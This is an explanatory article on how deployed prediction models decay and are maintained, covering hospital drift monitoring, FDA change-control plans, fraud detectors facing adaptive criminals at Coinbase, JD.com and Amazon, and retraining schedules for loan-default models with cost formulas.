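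Every update also means new testing. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, calls for repeating all the tests done before the original launch. A hospital that buys its models can't leave this testing to the vendor. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns that a new version's improvements may not carry over to local practice.

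*Label delay*, the time between making a prediction and learning whether it was right, limits how quickly hospitals can detect and repair drift. The delay is short for the antibiotic-resistance tool, because routine laboratory results show whether its predictions were right. It is much longer for predictions of ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke, which *Temporal Drift in Action* (2026) studied using data from Bradford, England. A prediction made in 2026 can't be fully checked until 2036. The study found that recalibrating at fixed intervals was reasonably accurate and had the practical advantage of requiring a predictable amount of work.

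Small hospitals are at a disadvantage even without label delay. The Toronto monitor worked best when it tested 1,000 admissions at a time. If each patient is counted once, the seven hospitals together admitted that many in about four weeks, but the average hospital among them would have needed about six months.

Published figures for the cost or staffing of this work are hard to find. Keyes and colleagues name effort and cost as obstacles for health systems with limited resources. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), a review of how researchers have evaluated medical AI after development, also lists staffing and data linkage among the constraints. There is no accepted figure for the yearly cost of maintaining one model, so any estimate of a model's benefit after upkeep has to assume that cost.

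### When a model's success spoils its data

Maintaining a model relies on records of what happened to patients. Those records can make the model look worse when staff act on its warnings, as Kopanitsa acknowledged. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that acting on predictions can also make a model look better. A prediction that a patient will die may lead doctors to withdraw treatment, so the patient dies and the prediction looks right.

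The earlier example of 1,000 inpatients shows how much worse a successful model can look. Before any drift, the model flagged 274 patients, 64 of whom were going to deteriorate, and missed another 26 who were too. If nurses prevent deterioration in half of the 64, only 32 alerts look correct in the records. The share of alerts that look correct falls from 23% to 12%, and apparent sensitivity falls from 71% to 55%, even though the model is as accurate as before and its alerts helped 32 patients.

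Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, found errors of this kind in simulations. When a model's alerts raised the probability of treatment by 0.16, its measured sensitivity was off by about 40% and the share of alerts that looked correct by about 65%. Their proposed correction is

$$\text{true share of correct alerts} = P(D \mid A) - \frac{CE(M)}{P(A)}$$

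where P(D | A) is the observed share of flagged patients who deteriorate, P(A) is the share of all patients whom the model flags, and CE(M) is the model's effect on the overall rate of deterioration. In the example, CE(M) is −0.032, because the model prevented 32 cases per 1,000 patients, and the formula gives back the true 23%.

A real hospital doesn't know how many cases it prevented. It has to estimate how well the treatment works, and this estimate is reliable only if the records contain everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome, which the hospital can't check from the data. It could instead hide the predictions for a random group of patients and evaluate the model on them, but this is hard to defend ethically once the model is part of normal care.

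Retraining on such records can make the model itself worse. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this using data from 130,000 patients. In one experiment, they divided intensive-care records into ten periods, trained a model on one period to predict death, and simulated its use in the next. They assumed that 5% of its correct warnings saved the patient, changed those records from death to survival, and retrained the model. After one retraining, the AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. With the alarm set to catch 90% of deaths, false alarms rose from 56 to 73 per 100 survivors (specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27). Performance roughly levelled off after one or two rounds. Neither marking the patients affected by a warning nor leaving them out of the data restored the lost specificity.

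Successful warnings may not explain the whole decline. The simulation also assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model had rightly judged to be at low risk died because staff neglected them. If a tenth of intensive-care patients die, that adds about four deaths per 1,000 patients, nearly as many as the warnings prevent. The results at higher success rates also suggest another cause. Averaged over all rounds of retraining, specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48 when 5% of correct warnings saved the patient, and only a little further, to 0.41, when 50% did. Still, the mechanism is real, and one model's successes can also make another model worse. When Vaid and colleagues simulated a model that prevented kidney injuries, a model for predicting deaths that they trained afterwards also performed worse.

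*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) shows mathematically that repeated updating can even make predictions swing back and forth. For example, if a model rates a group of patients as high-risk, doctors treat them and few become ill. The retrained model rates the group as low-risk, so doctors stop treating it and the illness returns.

### US rules for updating a device

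The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices, including many AI models, and an update can require a new application. A manufacturer can avoid this by submitting a *predetermined change control plan* with the original application. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their possible effects. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The FDA finalised this guidance in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that such guidance is not legally enforceable.

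Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, has used such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the retrained version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, on patients whose data had not been used to train it. It also had to perform no worse than the old version in subgroups of patients.

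Few manufacturers have followed this route. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had a plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%).

A plan also permits upkeep but doesn't guarantee it, and it covers only changes that the manufacturer foresaw. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* notes that similar plans in the European Union are also limited to foreseen changes. The cost of a new assessment there often leads manufacturers to sell models that never change. These models are easier to regulate, but they will drift like the ones Kopanitsa studied.

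The FDA has done less to settle how manufacturers should measure performance after a device goes into use. Its 2025 draft guidance discussed monitoring for data drift, according to *From Bench to Bedside*. In *AI as health care*, the law firm Hogan Lovells lists new frameworks for evaluating real-world performance among the agency's priorities for 2026 and describes them as still to come. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

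Regulators have little published experience to build on. El Arab and colleagues searched four databases up to February 2026 and found 628 separate records, of which only 18 met their criteria. The Toronto replay is one of the 18, and only a few of the others followed a system in live use, mostly in radiology and in rich countries. None was a trial that tested whether monitoring improves patients' health. More monitoring probably takes place than the review found, because El Arab and colleagues did not systematically search preprints, regulators' databases or hospitals' own reports. The few results also differ. One model performed much worse as soon as researchers tested it on new patients, while another, which researchers monitored in real time without showing its predictions to doctors, remained stable as clinical conditions changed.

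## Payment fraud detection against criminals who adapt

Payment fraudsters adapt to evade detection, whereas patients do not change their symptoms to get past a sepsis score. A fraud detector estimates how likely a payment is to be fraudulent, usually within a second or two, and the payment company blocks the payment if the estimate is too high. Criminals whose payments fail vary the amount or the account until one goes through. They repeat what worked until the company retrains the detector, then start searching again. Detectors of AI-generated images also face adversaries who adapt.

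### Labels that come late or never

A criminal learns almost at once whether a payment went through, but the company learns whether it was fraud much later, typically when a customer disputes the charge and the bank reverses it (a *chargeback*). Because of this delay, payment companies commonly allow 120 days or more when evaluating a fraud model, according to Solozobov's *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026). Building and approving a new model also takes time, and *When to Retrain* (2026) points out that the old one stays in use in the meantime. With both delays, confirming a suspected problem can take six months or longer, according to Solozobov.

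If the company blocks a payment, it never gets a label showing whether the payment was fraudulent, because no money moves and nobody has anything to dispute. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses training data from the online marketplace eBay. For February 2026, the data contained 2.06 million approved payments with known outcomes and 3.91 million blocked payments with unknown outcomes.

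When blocked payments get no labels, retraining can undo a fraud detector's success. Suppose 2,000 payments of a certain type arrive in a month and half are fraudulent. The detector blocks 950 of the frauds and 50 of the honest payments. Only the remaining 50 frauds and 950 honest payments get labels, so a model retrained on them would estimate the fraud risk for this type at 5% rather than 50%. It would let such payments through, and the fraud would return. Similarly, when doctors successfully treat the patients a hospital model flags, repeated retraining can make the model alternate between flagging such patients and missing them.

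Qu and colleagues dealt with this by training a new system on the blocked payments as well, using the latest risk scores in place of the missing labels. At a given level of fraud caught, its precision (the share of blocked money that was fraudulent) was on average 3.4 percentage points higher than that of a similar system trained only on labelled payments. They warn that the scores can pass on the old detector's mistakes. A company could get true labels by letting through a random sample of the payments it would normally block, but it would have to pay for the fraud among them.

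### Nine weeks of payments at Coinbase

In *SR-Fraud*, Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026) tested how much retraining helps, using payments from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. They replayed nine weeks of payments in order, 16,140 in total, including 813 confirmed frauds. They kept all the frauds but only a sample of the legitimate payments, so the 5% fraud rate is higher than the real one. Coinbase's existing checks had let all of these payments through, so they had missed all of these frauds.

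The baseline was a conventional model made of many decision trees. Tan and colleagues trained it on earlier months, set it to block the riskiest 5% of payments, and left it unchanged. They retrained a second copy every month, using only labels at least two weeks old. Retraining raised precision by 4.2 percentage points and recall, the share of frauds the model blocks, by 4.1 points. Tan and colleagues publish only these differences, not absolute scores. The gain in recall means that the retrained model blocked 33 more of the 813 frauds.

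In week 8 the number of frauds jumped to 235, from an average of 68 in the previous weeks. A single coordinated attack of many small payments accounted for 206 of them. Both versions of the model missed much of the attack, although the retrained one caught 19 more of the 206 than the fixed one. The best retraining interval depends on what each retraining costs, but no schedule could have solved this problem, because labels took two weeks to arrive and the first ones from the attack came after the nine weeks were over.

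Tan and colleagues compared these models with their own system, SR-Fraud. A language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the best version) reads each payment alongside up to 15 of the same user's recent payments and rates its risk from 1 to 5. The system blocks any payment rated 4 or 5. Once a week, a second language model reviews the errors revealed by chargebacks and proposes rules for borderline cases. A conventional program checks each proposed rule against labelled payments before it takes effect.

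SR-Fraud's recall was 12.3 points higher than the fixed model's over the nine weeks and 41.7 points higher on the week-8 attack. But it also blocked more payments, about 6.1% of them, so Tan and colleagues repeated the comparison with each system blocking 982 payments. The table converts their percentages into numbers of frauds.

| Extra frauds caught compared with the fixed model | All frauds (813) | Week-8 attack (206) | All other frauds (607) | High-value frauds (55) |
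|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained monthly | +37 | +21 | +16 | −1 |
| SR-Fraud | +67 | +71 | −4 | +5 |

SR-Fraud's whole advantage came from one attack. On the other 607 frauds, it did slightly worse than a model that was never updated, while the retrained model did slightly better. Across all frauds, the gap of 30 between SR-Fraud and the retrained model is within the margin of error. Retraining did not help with high-value frauds, which accounted for most of the preventable losses, though 55 cases are too few to show that it did harm.

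SR-Fraud caught the attack without first learning about it. Its weekly rules were subject to the same two-week delay, and the language model without any rules did almost as well on the attack, with a recall 38.4 points above the fixed model's. The language model had seen no labelled examples of the attack but could compare each payment with the user's normal behaviour. In a test on users with at least three earlier payments, it blocked 61% of payments when Tan and colleagues gave it the history of a different, randomly chosen user. A detector that looks for departures from a person's own habits may therefore lose accuracy more slowly than one that looks for known kinds of fraud.

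The weekly rule updates added little to recall. When Tan and colleagues froze the rules before the nine weeks began, recall was only 0.5 points lower, or about four frauds. When they weighted each fraud by its value, recall was 4.3 points lower. Switching from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to a newer language model, Sonnet 5, without the rules lowered recall by 22 points. A company that rents its model could therefore catch less fraud when the supplier retires the old version.

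Every payment in the data had gone through and had a known outcome, which also gave a rare chance to measure the effect of missing labels. With labels for the payments it would have blocked, the system's recall would have been 2.7 points higher, partly because it would have blocked 6.6% of payments rather than 6.1%.

A replay can't show how criminals would respond to the new system. The attackers in week 8 were facing Coinbase's existing defences, not SR-Fraud. A criminal who knew that a detector compared payments with a user's history could build up a normal-looking history first, and the nine-week replay doesn't test how well SR-Fraud would detect that.

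### Upkeep at JD.com and Amazon

*SHERLOCK* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), published by the Chinese online retailer JD.com, describes a language-model system in live use that investigates suspicious cases and writes up its reasoning for human analysts. In a trial, analysts accepted 82% of its output, compared with 31% of the older system's, and the average review took 3 minutes instead of 15.

Lu and colleagues then tracked the acceptance rate for 90 days. Whenever its seven-day average fell 5% below the level it had settled at after the last update, the system started a new round of training on cases that analysts had corrected. After the first of two rounds, which began on day 32, acceptance rose for about a week and settled at 86%. After the second, it settled at 87%.

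A loss of 5% in 32 days corresponds to a decay rate of about 0.6 per year, or a half-life of 14 months. The true rate may have been higher, since the fall could have started well after day 1. The ranking ability of Kopanitsa's sepsis model had a half-life of four to five years. The two figures measure different things, but they are consistent with models decaying faster against opponents.

The record is imperfect evidence of decay and repair. Analysts' acceptance of the system's conclusions doesn't measure how much fraud was caught, and analysts who read a fluent explanation before making up their own minds may accept some wrong conclusions. JD.com also didn't keep an unmaintained copy running for comparison, so part of the recovery might have happened without the updates. Lu and colleagues attribute the declines to changing criminal tactics, but new kinds of legitimate business could also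 have caused them. They describe the updates as autonomous, although the training data came from corrections that expert analysts made during their daily work. That labour is part of the system's upkeep, even if it doesn't appear as a separate cost.

Amazon's system is built around the expectation that criminals will adapt. Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, describe a method that combines the scores of several fraud detectors and keeps adjusting how much weight each one gets. The company investigates an order if the expected profit from doing so is higher than the expected profit from letting it pass. If v is the order's value, m the profit margin, d the share of the value lost to an undetected fraud, c the cost of an investigation, and f the cost of annoying an honest customer, the order should pass when its probability of fraud is below

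$$s_{\max} = 1 - \frac{vd - c}{v(m+d) + f}$$

For example, suppose the margin is 10%, an undetected fraud costs 90% of the order's value, an investigation costs $5, and annoying an honest customer costs $20. Amazon would then investigate a $500 order if the risk of fraud exceeded 14%, but a $50 order only if it exceeded 43%. This gives criminals a reason to place cheap orders and keep each one just under the limit for investigation. Butler and colleagues write that fraudsters "poke" around the system for holes, and that a fraud pattern can then emerge close to the limit.

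FraudFox responds by giving more weight to labelled orders near the limit. The weight is

$$\gamma = \beta e^{-\alpha D}$$

where D is the order's distance from the limit and α and β are settings that the company chooses. The system also gradually forgets old orders, so that recent fraud counts for more. Forgetting makes sense if criminals have abandoned a tactic, but it could leave the system exposed if they come back to it.

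The evidence that all this works is thin. Butler and colleagues show a graph in which losses fall after Amazon introduced the system, but give no figures. They also ran a simulation in which a good detector and a useless one swapped quality partway through. Losses stayed high with fixed weights and came down with FraudFox, fastest when it forgot old data. The simulation shows that the system can recover from a sudden change, but not that it can keep up with an opponent who reacts to each recovery.

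### Fixed models that did not clearly decay

*Tree Boosting Methods for Balanced and Imbalanced Classification* (Velarde, Weichert and colleagues, 2025) found almost no decay in a study at the telecoms company Vodafone. The study compared a model trained once on 10,000 cases and tested on five later batches with a new model trained before each batch. Both approaches had an average F1 score of 0.87. (The F1 score combines precision and recall, and 1 is the best possible score.) The fixed model performed slightly worse in the last two batches, and the paper recommends retraining once performance starts to fall.

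This counts against the view that a model facing dishonest people must decay quickly, but the study is a mild test of that view. The task was to assess the risk posed by customers, for example when they applied for credit, which gives criminals fewer chances to experiment than card payments do. In the data for this test, 45% of cases were positive, far more than in payment fraud. Velarde and colleagues also don't say how many months the batches covered, so readers can't calculate a decay rate from their result.

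Decay looks much faster in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, October 2026). Ozechi trained an *isolation forest* on the earliest 60% of a public dataset of about 590,000 online payments, then applied it unchanged to four later periods. An isolation forest makes random cuts through the data and flags the payments that are easiest to separate from the rest, assuming that fraud is unusual. It doesn't use fraud labels. The trained model's F1 score fell from 0.27 in the first period to 0.20 in the last. The area under its precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, fell by 46%. Models retrained on later data had F1 scores 6 to 10% higher than the fixed model's, but their scores declined too.

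Ozechi treats retraining as a partial remedy for decay, but the results suggest that much of the decline had another cause. One retrained model did worse on the last period than on the first even though it was trained on data from the last period, so it can't have been out of date. A more likely explanation is that fraud in the later periods stood out less, which would make it harder for any model of this type to find.

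Ozechi also trained a model on the same early data using fraud labels, and its AUROC did not fall significantly in any later period. Two tests found no concept drift. These results don't fully contradict the isolation forest's decline, because precision, unlike AUROC, depends on how common fraud is. But they suggest that a company with good labels would have had little need to fix its model.

At eBay, precision swung so much from month to month that the swings would hide any ordinary decay. When the existing detector was set to catch 80% of fraud by value, its precision was 61% in April 2026 and 19% in May. Qu and colleagues trained a new system on data from February, and its average lead over the existing detector shrank from 5.9 points in April to 2.3 in July. The shrinking lead could be a sign of decay, but it is weak evidence either way because a lead of a few points means something different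 when precision is 61% than when it is 19%.

### Adaptation, ordinary drift and a changing fraud rate

A fall in precision has at least three possible causes. Criminals may have adapted to the detector, customers may have changed their habits, or there may simply be less fraud. The effect of the fraud rate is the easiest to calculate. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{false-positive rate}} \times \frac{\text{fraud rate}}{1-\text{fraud rate}}$$

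where the false-positive rate is the share of honest payments that the detector blocks. If fraud becomes rarer, precision falls even when the detector is as good as before at telling fraud from honest payments.

In Ozechi's data, the fraud rate was 4.3% in the first period, 3.1% in the third and 3.8% in the last. The detector's performance fell most steeply between the second and third periods, when the fraud rate also dropped. Ozechi doesn't report precision and recall separately, but if both were 0.27 in the first period, the lower fraud rate in the last would reduce the F1 score to about 0.255, a drop that would account for roughly a fifth of the actual decline. The F1 score also kept falling in the last period, when fraud had become more common again.

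By the same formula, a lower fraud rate is unlikely to explain eBay's swing in precision. Precision of 61% corresponds to odds of 1.58, and 19% to odds of 0.24. For the fraud rate alone to explain the change, fraud's share of money spent would have had to fall by about 85% in a month. Qu and colleagues attribute the swing to a shift in the mix of fraud, which is more plausible, since some kinds are much harder to detect than others. The mix can change because criminals adapt, but also because one gang stops and another starts.

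Ordinary changes in customers' habits often follow a recognisable pattern. *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019) measured how easily a classifier could distinguish any two days of Belgian in-store card payments. The days fell into four groups: working days, Saturdays, Sundays and school holidays. These shifts recur every week or year, so a model can learn them once. Adding the type of day as an input improved the area under the precision-recall curve by 2.5%.

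*Feature-Context Consistency* (2026) proposes a way to distinguish criminals' adaptation from ordinary drift without labels. It scores how well each item in a network, such as an account, fits its context. Natural drift should change the scores gradually and preserve the usual relationships, whereas an attack should break those relationships at once. This distinction is reasonable for crude attacks, but it can mistake an abrupt change with no adversary for an attack, such as the shift in hospital data during Ontario's first lockdown, and it can miss a criminal who changes tactics slowly. The method's guarantee also assumes that the attacker's context is random, but a skilled attacker would try to choose a convincing one.

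On the same public dataset that Ozechi used, Solozobov tested a monitor that combines warning signs and needs no labels. It detected every artificial shift that changed the inputs, but none in which fraud changed while the inputs kept the same distribution. The Toronto hospitals' monitor also missed this second kind of shift, which is what criminals are trying to produce when they make their payments look like everyone else's.

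A company could get better evidence of adaptation by moving its detector's blocking limit. If criminals are reacting to the detector, frauds should cluster just below the limit and move with it. A shift in customers' habits should not follow the limit. Butler and colleagues describe such clustering at Amazon but illustrate it with a sketch rather than data. The Coinbase and JD.com papers also do not show that criminals changed tactics because of the detector. Some very likely did, but how much of the decay they caused is unknown.

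### What adapting costs the criminals

Criminals also have to keep replacing their stolen cards and accounts. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports how long cards stayed usable after a first fraud in one real system. A card had a 1% chance of being blocked within an hour and a 30% chance within a day, and most were blocked within a week to ten days. A constant loss of 30% a day fits these figures well and gives a stolen card a half-life of just under two days. The paper finds that thieves therefore use a card several times in quick succession. Tan and colleagues note that confirmed fraud also usually puts the account on a blocklist.

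Replacing cards takes effort because many stolen numbers no longer work. To find the ones that do, criminals make thousands of small test charges, which gives payment companies another chance to catch them. The payment company Stripe says a new model raised the share of these card-testing attacks it detected on its largest users from 59% to 97%, according to WhiteSight, a financial-technology publication. Attacks on Stripe fell by 80% while they rose across the industry. If the figures are right, some criminals probably moved to companies with weaker detectors, in which case Stripe benefited more than the public did.

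Criminals also have to work out what a detector will accept, often with little information. Lunghi's (2025) doctoral thesis on card fraud found that fraudsters know little about the cards they steal, such as how the owner normally spends. Standard algorithms for fooling machine-learning models did poorly under these conditions. But Lunghi also designed an attack that, despite limited knowledge, learns by trial and error which fraudulent payments get through. Such automation could help criminals renew their methods more easily, as language models have helped JD.com investigate them.

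The instructions for a fraud method can therefore survive long after the method stops making money. To keep profiting, criminals need new cards and accounts, and they must find a new gap whenever a company closes the old one. Their main advantage is speed, since they can test a change in seconds while the company waits weeks for labels showing which payments were fraudulent.

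## A loan-default model and the question of when to retrain

Hospitals and payment companies must decide how often to retrain their models. Retraining too rarely reduces a model's benefit because its predictions become outdated, while retraining too often wastes staff time. Consumer lending is useful for studying this trade-off because a public dataset covers more than a decade of loans. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) uses 1,347,681 loans that the American company LendingClub issued between June 2007 and December 2018. About 20% of them defaulted.

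### Four ways to maintain the model

Rahman and Tabassum trained a model on the loans from before 2010 to estimate the risk of default from ten inputs, such as income, credit score and the purpose of the loan. They then replayed 2010 to 2018 one year at a time under four policies:

- Never update the model.
- Recalibrate it every year. This adjusts the risk estimates to fit the previous year's defaults but doesn't improve the ranking of borrowers.
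- Retrain it every year on the previous three years of loans.
- Update it only when the inputs have drifted. Moderate drift leads to recalibration if calibration is poor, and severe drift leads to retraining.

They charged 5 units for each retraining and 1 for each recalibration. They measured reliability with the AUROC and the calibration error, the average gap between predicted risks and observed default rates. They also measured volatility, the average size of the yearly change in these two figures, in either direction.

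| Policy | Average AUROC | Average calibration error | Volatility | Cost (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Update on drift | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

The model that was never updated had an advantage over guessing about a third smaller than that of the model retrained every year. Some of that gap may be due to limited training data rather than decay, because LendingClub was still a small company in 2009 and the first model had far fewer loans to learn from than the later ones.

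Updating on drift achieved 62% of the improvement in AUROC for 27% of the cost. The real saving was probably larger, because the 12 units counted for this policy seem to include 5 for training the first model. Its one retraining and two recalibrations should cost only 7. The never-update policy was not charged for the first model, and the first of the nine yearly retrainings used the same loans as that model. Without the initial training, updating on drift cost 7 units and retraining yearly cost 40.

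Rahman and Tabassum put most weight on volatility, where updating on drift did best, but this is the weakest part of their case. The margins of error for that policy and for yearly retraining overlap almost completely. Volatility also rises when performance improves, and a model that performed equally badly every year would get a perfect score. When they counted only declines, yearly retraining was the steadiest policy. They also chose the drift thresholds using the same nine years on which they tested them, which a lender in 2010 could not have done.

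The study doesn't put a value on better predictions, so it can't show whether the extra 0.02 of AUROC from yearly retraining was worth the extra cost. To judge that, a lender needs to express both the improvement and the cost in money.

### The simplest retraining rule

Suppose that a model's losses grow by a dollars per month for each month since its last refresh, and that a refresh costs c dollars. After t months, the model is losing at dollars a month, and over an interval of T months these losses add up to aT²/2. Adding the cost of one refresh and dividing by T gives the average monthly cost:

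$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{aT}{2}$$

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where its derivative, −c/T² + a/2, is zero, which gives

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{a}} \qquad \text{and a monthly cost of} \qquad \sqrt{2ac}$$

(The engineer Ford W. Harris derived the same formula in 1913 to work out how much stock a factory should order at a time.)

If losses grow by $2,000 a month and a refresh costs $36,000, the company should retrain every 6 months. It then spends an average of $6,000 a month on refreshes and loses another $6,000 a month to outdated predictions, for a total of $12,000. The exact interval matters little, since retraining every 3 months or every 12 would cost $15,000 a month.

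If the model decays four times as fast, a is $8,000, the best retraining interval falls to 3 months, and the monthly cost doubles to $24,000. The cost therefore rises more slowly than the decay rate, but it can still exceed the benefit. A model worth $20,000 a month when fresh leaves the company $8,000 a month better off under the slower decay, but isn't worth retraining under the faster decay.

The rule assumes that losses grow steadily. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) derives a limit on the number of retrainings without this assumption. Let L be the most that training one month later can change any month's losses. Over T months, going from r retrainings to r + 1 saves at most L(T − r)², so once that is less than the cost of retraining, further retraining costs more than it saves. With L at $2,000 and a cost of $36,000 per retraining, the limit is eight retrainings a year.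 The simple rule recommends two, which is within the limit but well below it.

### Fixed schedules and drift alarms

A fixed schedule can leave a company with a bad model for months after a sudden shift. Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, proposes a rule based on evidence that the world has changed:

$$\text{retrain if} \quad P(\text{shift}) > \frac{\text{cost of retraining}}{\text{cost of staying out of date}}$$

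In Katz's example, retraining costs about $1,000 and an outdated forecast costs $500 a day. If the next scheduled retraining is 20 days away, an outdated forecast would cost $10,000 by then, so a 10% chance of a shift is enough to justify retraining now.

*Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (2026), by Katz, who works at Airbnb, used simulations to test a related method. A second copy of the model learns from every new batch of data, and the method refreshes the model in use when the two copies differ more than they normally would under stable conditions. Compared with retraining on a fixed schedule, this reduced the combined cost of retraining and poor predictions by 39% on average after sudden shifts and by 27% under gradual drift.

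The schedule was a fairly weak baseline, though. When nothing changed, it still retrained about 47 times in 200 periods and cost three times as much as never retraining. Katz's method cost only 2.5% less than CUSUM, a standard alarm that adds up recent excess errors. Most of the gain over the schedule therefore came from retraining in response to evidence, rather than from the new way of measuring it.

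Katz also describes a case at Airbnb, where a change in payment policy in January 2024 led guests to book closer to their arrival dates. The alarm went off six weeks later, 16 weeks before the next scheduled retraining. By Katz's accounting, the alarm policy's losses over two years were 36% of the schedule's, but outsiders can't check this because the data are confidential.

*When to Retrain* reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 1,596 simulated runs in which the model stayed frozen between retrainings. Each policy could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times. On artificial data, a fixed schedule gave an accuracy of 70% after a sudden shift, compared with 62% for an alarm based on the error rate and 61% for a statistical drift detector. Under gradual drift, its lead was larger. The alarms did slightly better only when conditions kept switching back and forth, and that difference could be chance.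 The schedule also came first on LendingClub loans, with 70% against 67% and 69%. (A model that was never retrained scored 49%, but that figure says little about real lending because the runs added artificial drift to the loans.)

The error alarm used at least two-thirds of its retrainings on random noise before the drift began. The statistical detector often missed gradual drift because errors never jumped sharply enough to trigger it. Slower retraining even raised accuracy with the error alarm after a sudden shift, from 49% to 72%. The alarm could not trigger another retraining while one was under way, so some retrainings were left when the shift came.

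Differences in tuning probably explain much of the disagreement. Katz tuned the alarms on simulated histories like the ones used for testing, and Rahman and Tabassum tuned theirs on the test years themselves. *When to Retrain* tuned each alarm once per dataset, for sudden shifts only. A real lender has few past shifts to tune on, so its situation is closer to the one in *When to Retrain*. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) also found that a drift-triggered system avoided needless retraining when nothing changed but reacted "late and little" when drift did damage. A fixed schedule seems the safer default, perhaps with an alarm added for sudden shocks. *When to Retrain* leaves that combination to future work.

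Even when a detector catches a shift, retraining may not fix the model. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined eight supply-chain tasks after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Standard detectors found a shift in all eight, but the size of the shift barely predicted how badly the model failed. The models gave a set of likely answers for each case. Retraining every quarter raised the share of sets that included the right answer by 19 percentage points in one task, but only from 0% to 2% in another.

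Data from the middle of a shock can also be a poor guide to what follows. *Aeolus* (2025), a study of flight delays, tested models on data from September and October 2020. Models trained on data from March to August had an AUROC 0.023 lower than models trained only on July and August, when air traffic had partly recovered.

### What label delay adds to the cost

Solozobov (2026) says in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* that labels in consumer credit can take 12 to 36 months to arrive. A common definition of default is falling 90 days behind on payments within a year of receiving the loan. Amed, Chan and Banerjee (2025) point out in *PDx* that the data used to train a model on this definition is already a year old when the model launches.

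The simple rule can include this delay. If labels arrive d months late, a refreshed model starts out d months behind, and the average monthly cost becomes

$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{aT}{2} + ad$$

The new term doesn't depend on T, so the best interval in the example is still 6 months. But a 12-month delay triples the monthly cost from $12,000 to $36,000, and no retraining schedule can recover the extra $24,000. The new term also grows in proportion to the decay rate. If decay is four times as fast, the total rises to $120,000, which is 3.3 times as much. The square-root relationship, under which the total would only double, holds only where labels arrive quickly.

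Rahman and Tabassum avoided this problem by assuming that each year's defaults were known by the end of the year, as they acknowledge. *When to Retrain* found that a model that learns from every loan as soon as its label arrives needs no full retraining, but it made a similar assumption, that labels arrive immediately.

Monitoring the inputs doesn't make up for the missing labels. Solozobov's monitors missed pure concept drift on LendingClub loans, as the ones for hospitals and online payments did. The drift-triggered policy in Rahman and Tabassum's study has the same weakness even though it uses labels. It does nothing if the inputs have barely changed, however poor the AUROC has become.

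### When a refresh makes the model worse

Lenders, like payment companies, have no labels for the cases they turn down, because a rejected applicant never gets the chance to repay. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that repeated retraining on accepted applicants alone can produce a model arbitrarily far from the right one, even if applicants never change their behaviour. The LendingClub dataset contains only loans that the company granted, so the gains Rahman and Tabassum found from yearly retraining may not carry over to all applicants.

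*Patching the Blind Spots* (2026) found that even a carefully tuned update to a working fraud detector reduced the share of fraud it caught at a given precision by 7.7 percentage points on average. Full retraining reduced it far more. Leaving the model frozen and adding rules written by language models increased the share by 2.3 points.

A company can account for this risk by adding the expected damage to the cost of each refresh. If one refresh in five causes $140,000 of damage before anyone notices, the effective cost of each refresh in the example rises from $36,000 to $64,000. The best interval becomes 8 months, and the monthly cost rises to $16,000. If updates usually do harm, as they did for that fraud detector, the company should fix its labels before it retrains.

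Testing each new model before release reduces the danger. Amed and colleagues train a challenger every month and let it replace the current model only if it is better at predicting more recent loans. *A Classifier That Teaches Itself* (2026) describes a stricter check for a system that sorts documents. The check rejects any new version that does worse on a fixed set of examples never used for training, so that monthly retraining can run without staff. Under concept drift, however, the fixed examples go out of date, and the check could reject a model for correctly learning that the right answers have changed.

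### AI agents and the cost of a refresh

Some evidence suggests that AI agents reduce the engineering work. Meta (2026) describes an agent that proposes changes to the company's advertising models, runs the training and fixes failures over days or weeks, while engineers approve its plans and computing budgets. In its first use, three engineers prepared improvements for eight models. This work had previously taken two engineers per model, so the number per model fell by about 80%.

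If the whole cost of a refresh fell by that much, the monthly cost in the example without label delay would drop from $12,000 to about $5,200, and the company would retrain about every two and a half months. The saving is smaller than 80% because of the same square root that reduces the effect of faster decay. But Meta reported these figures itself and left out the cost of running the agent. The figures also describe work on improving models, which may be harder or easier to automate than preventing their decay.

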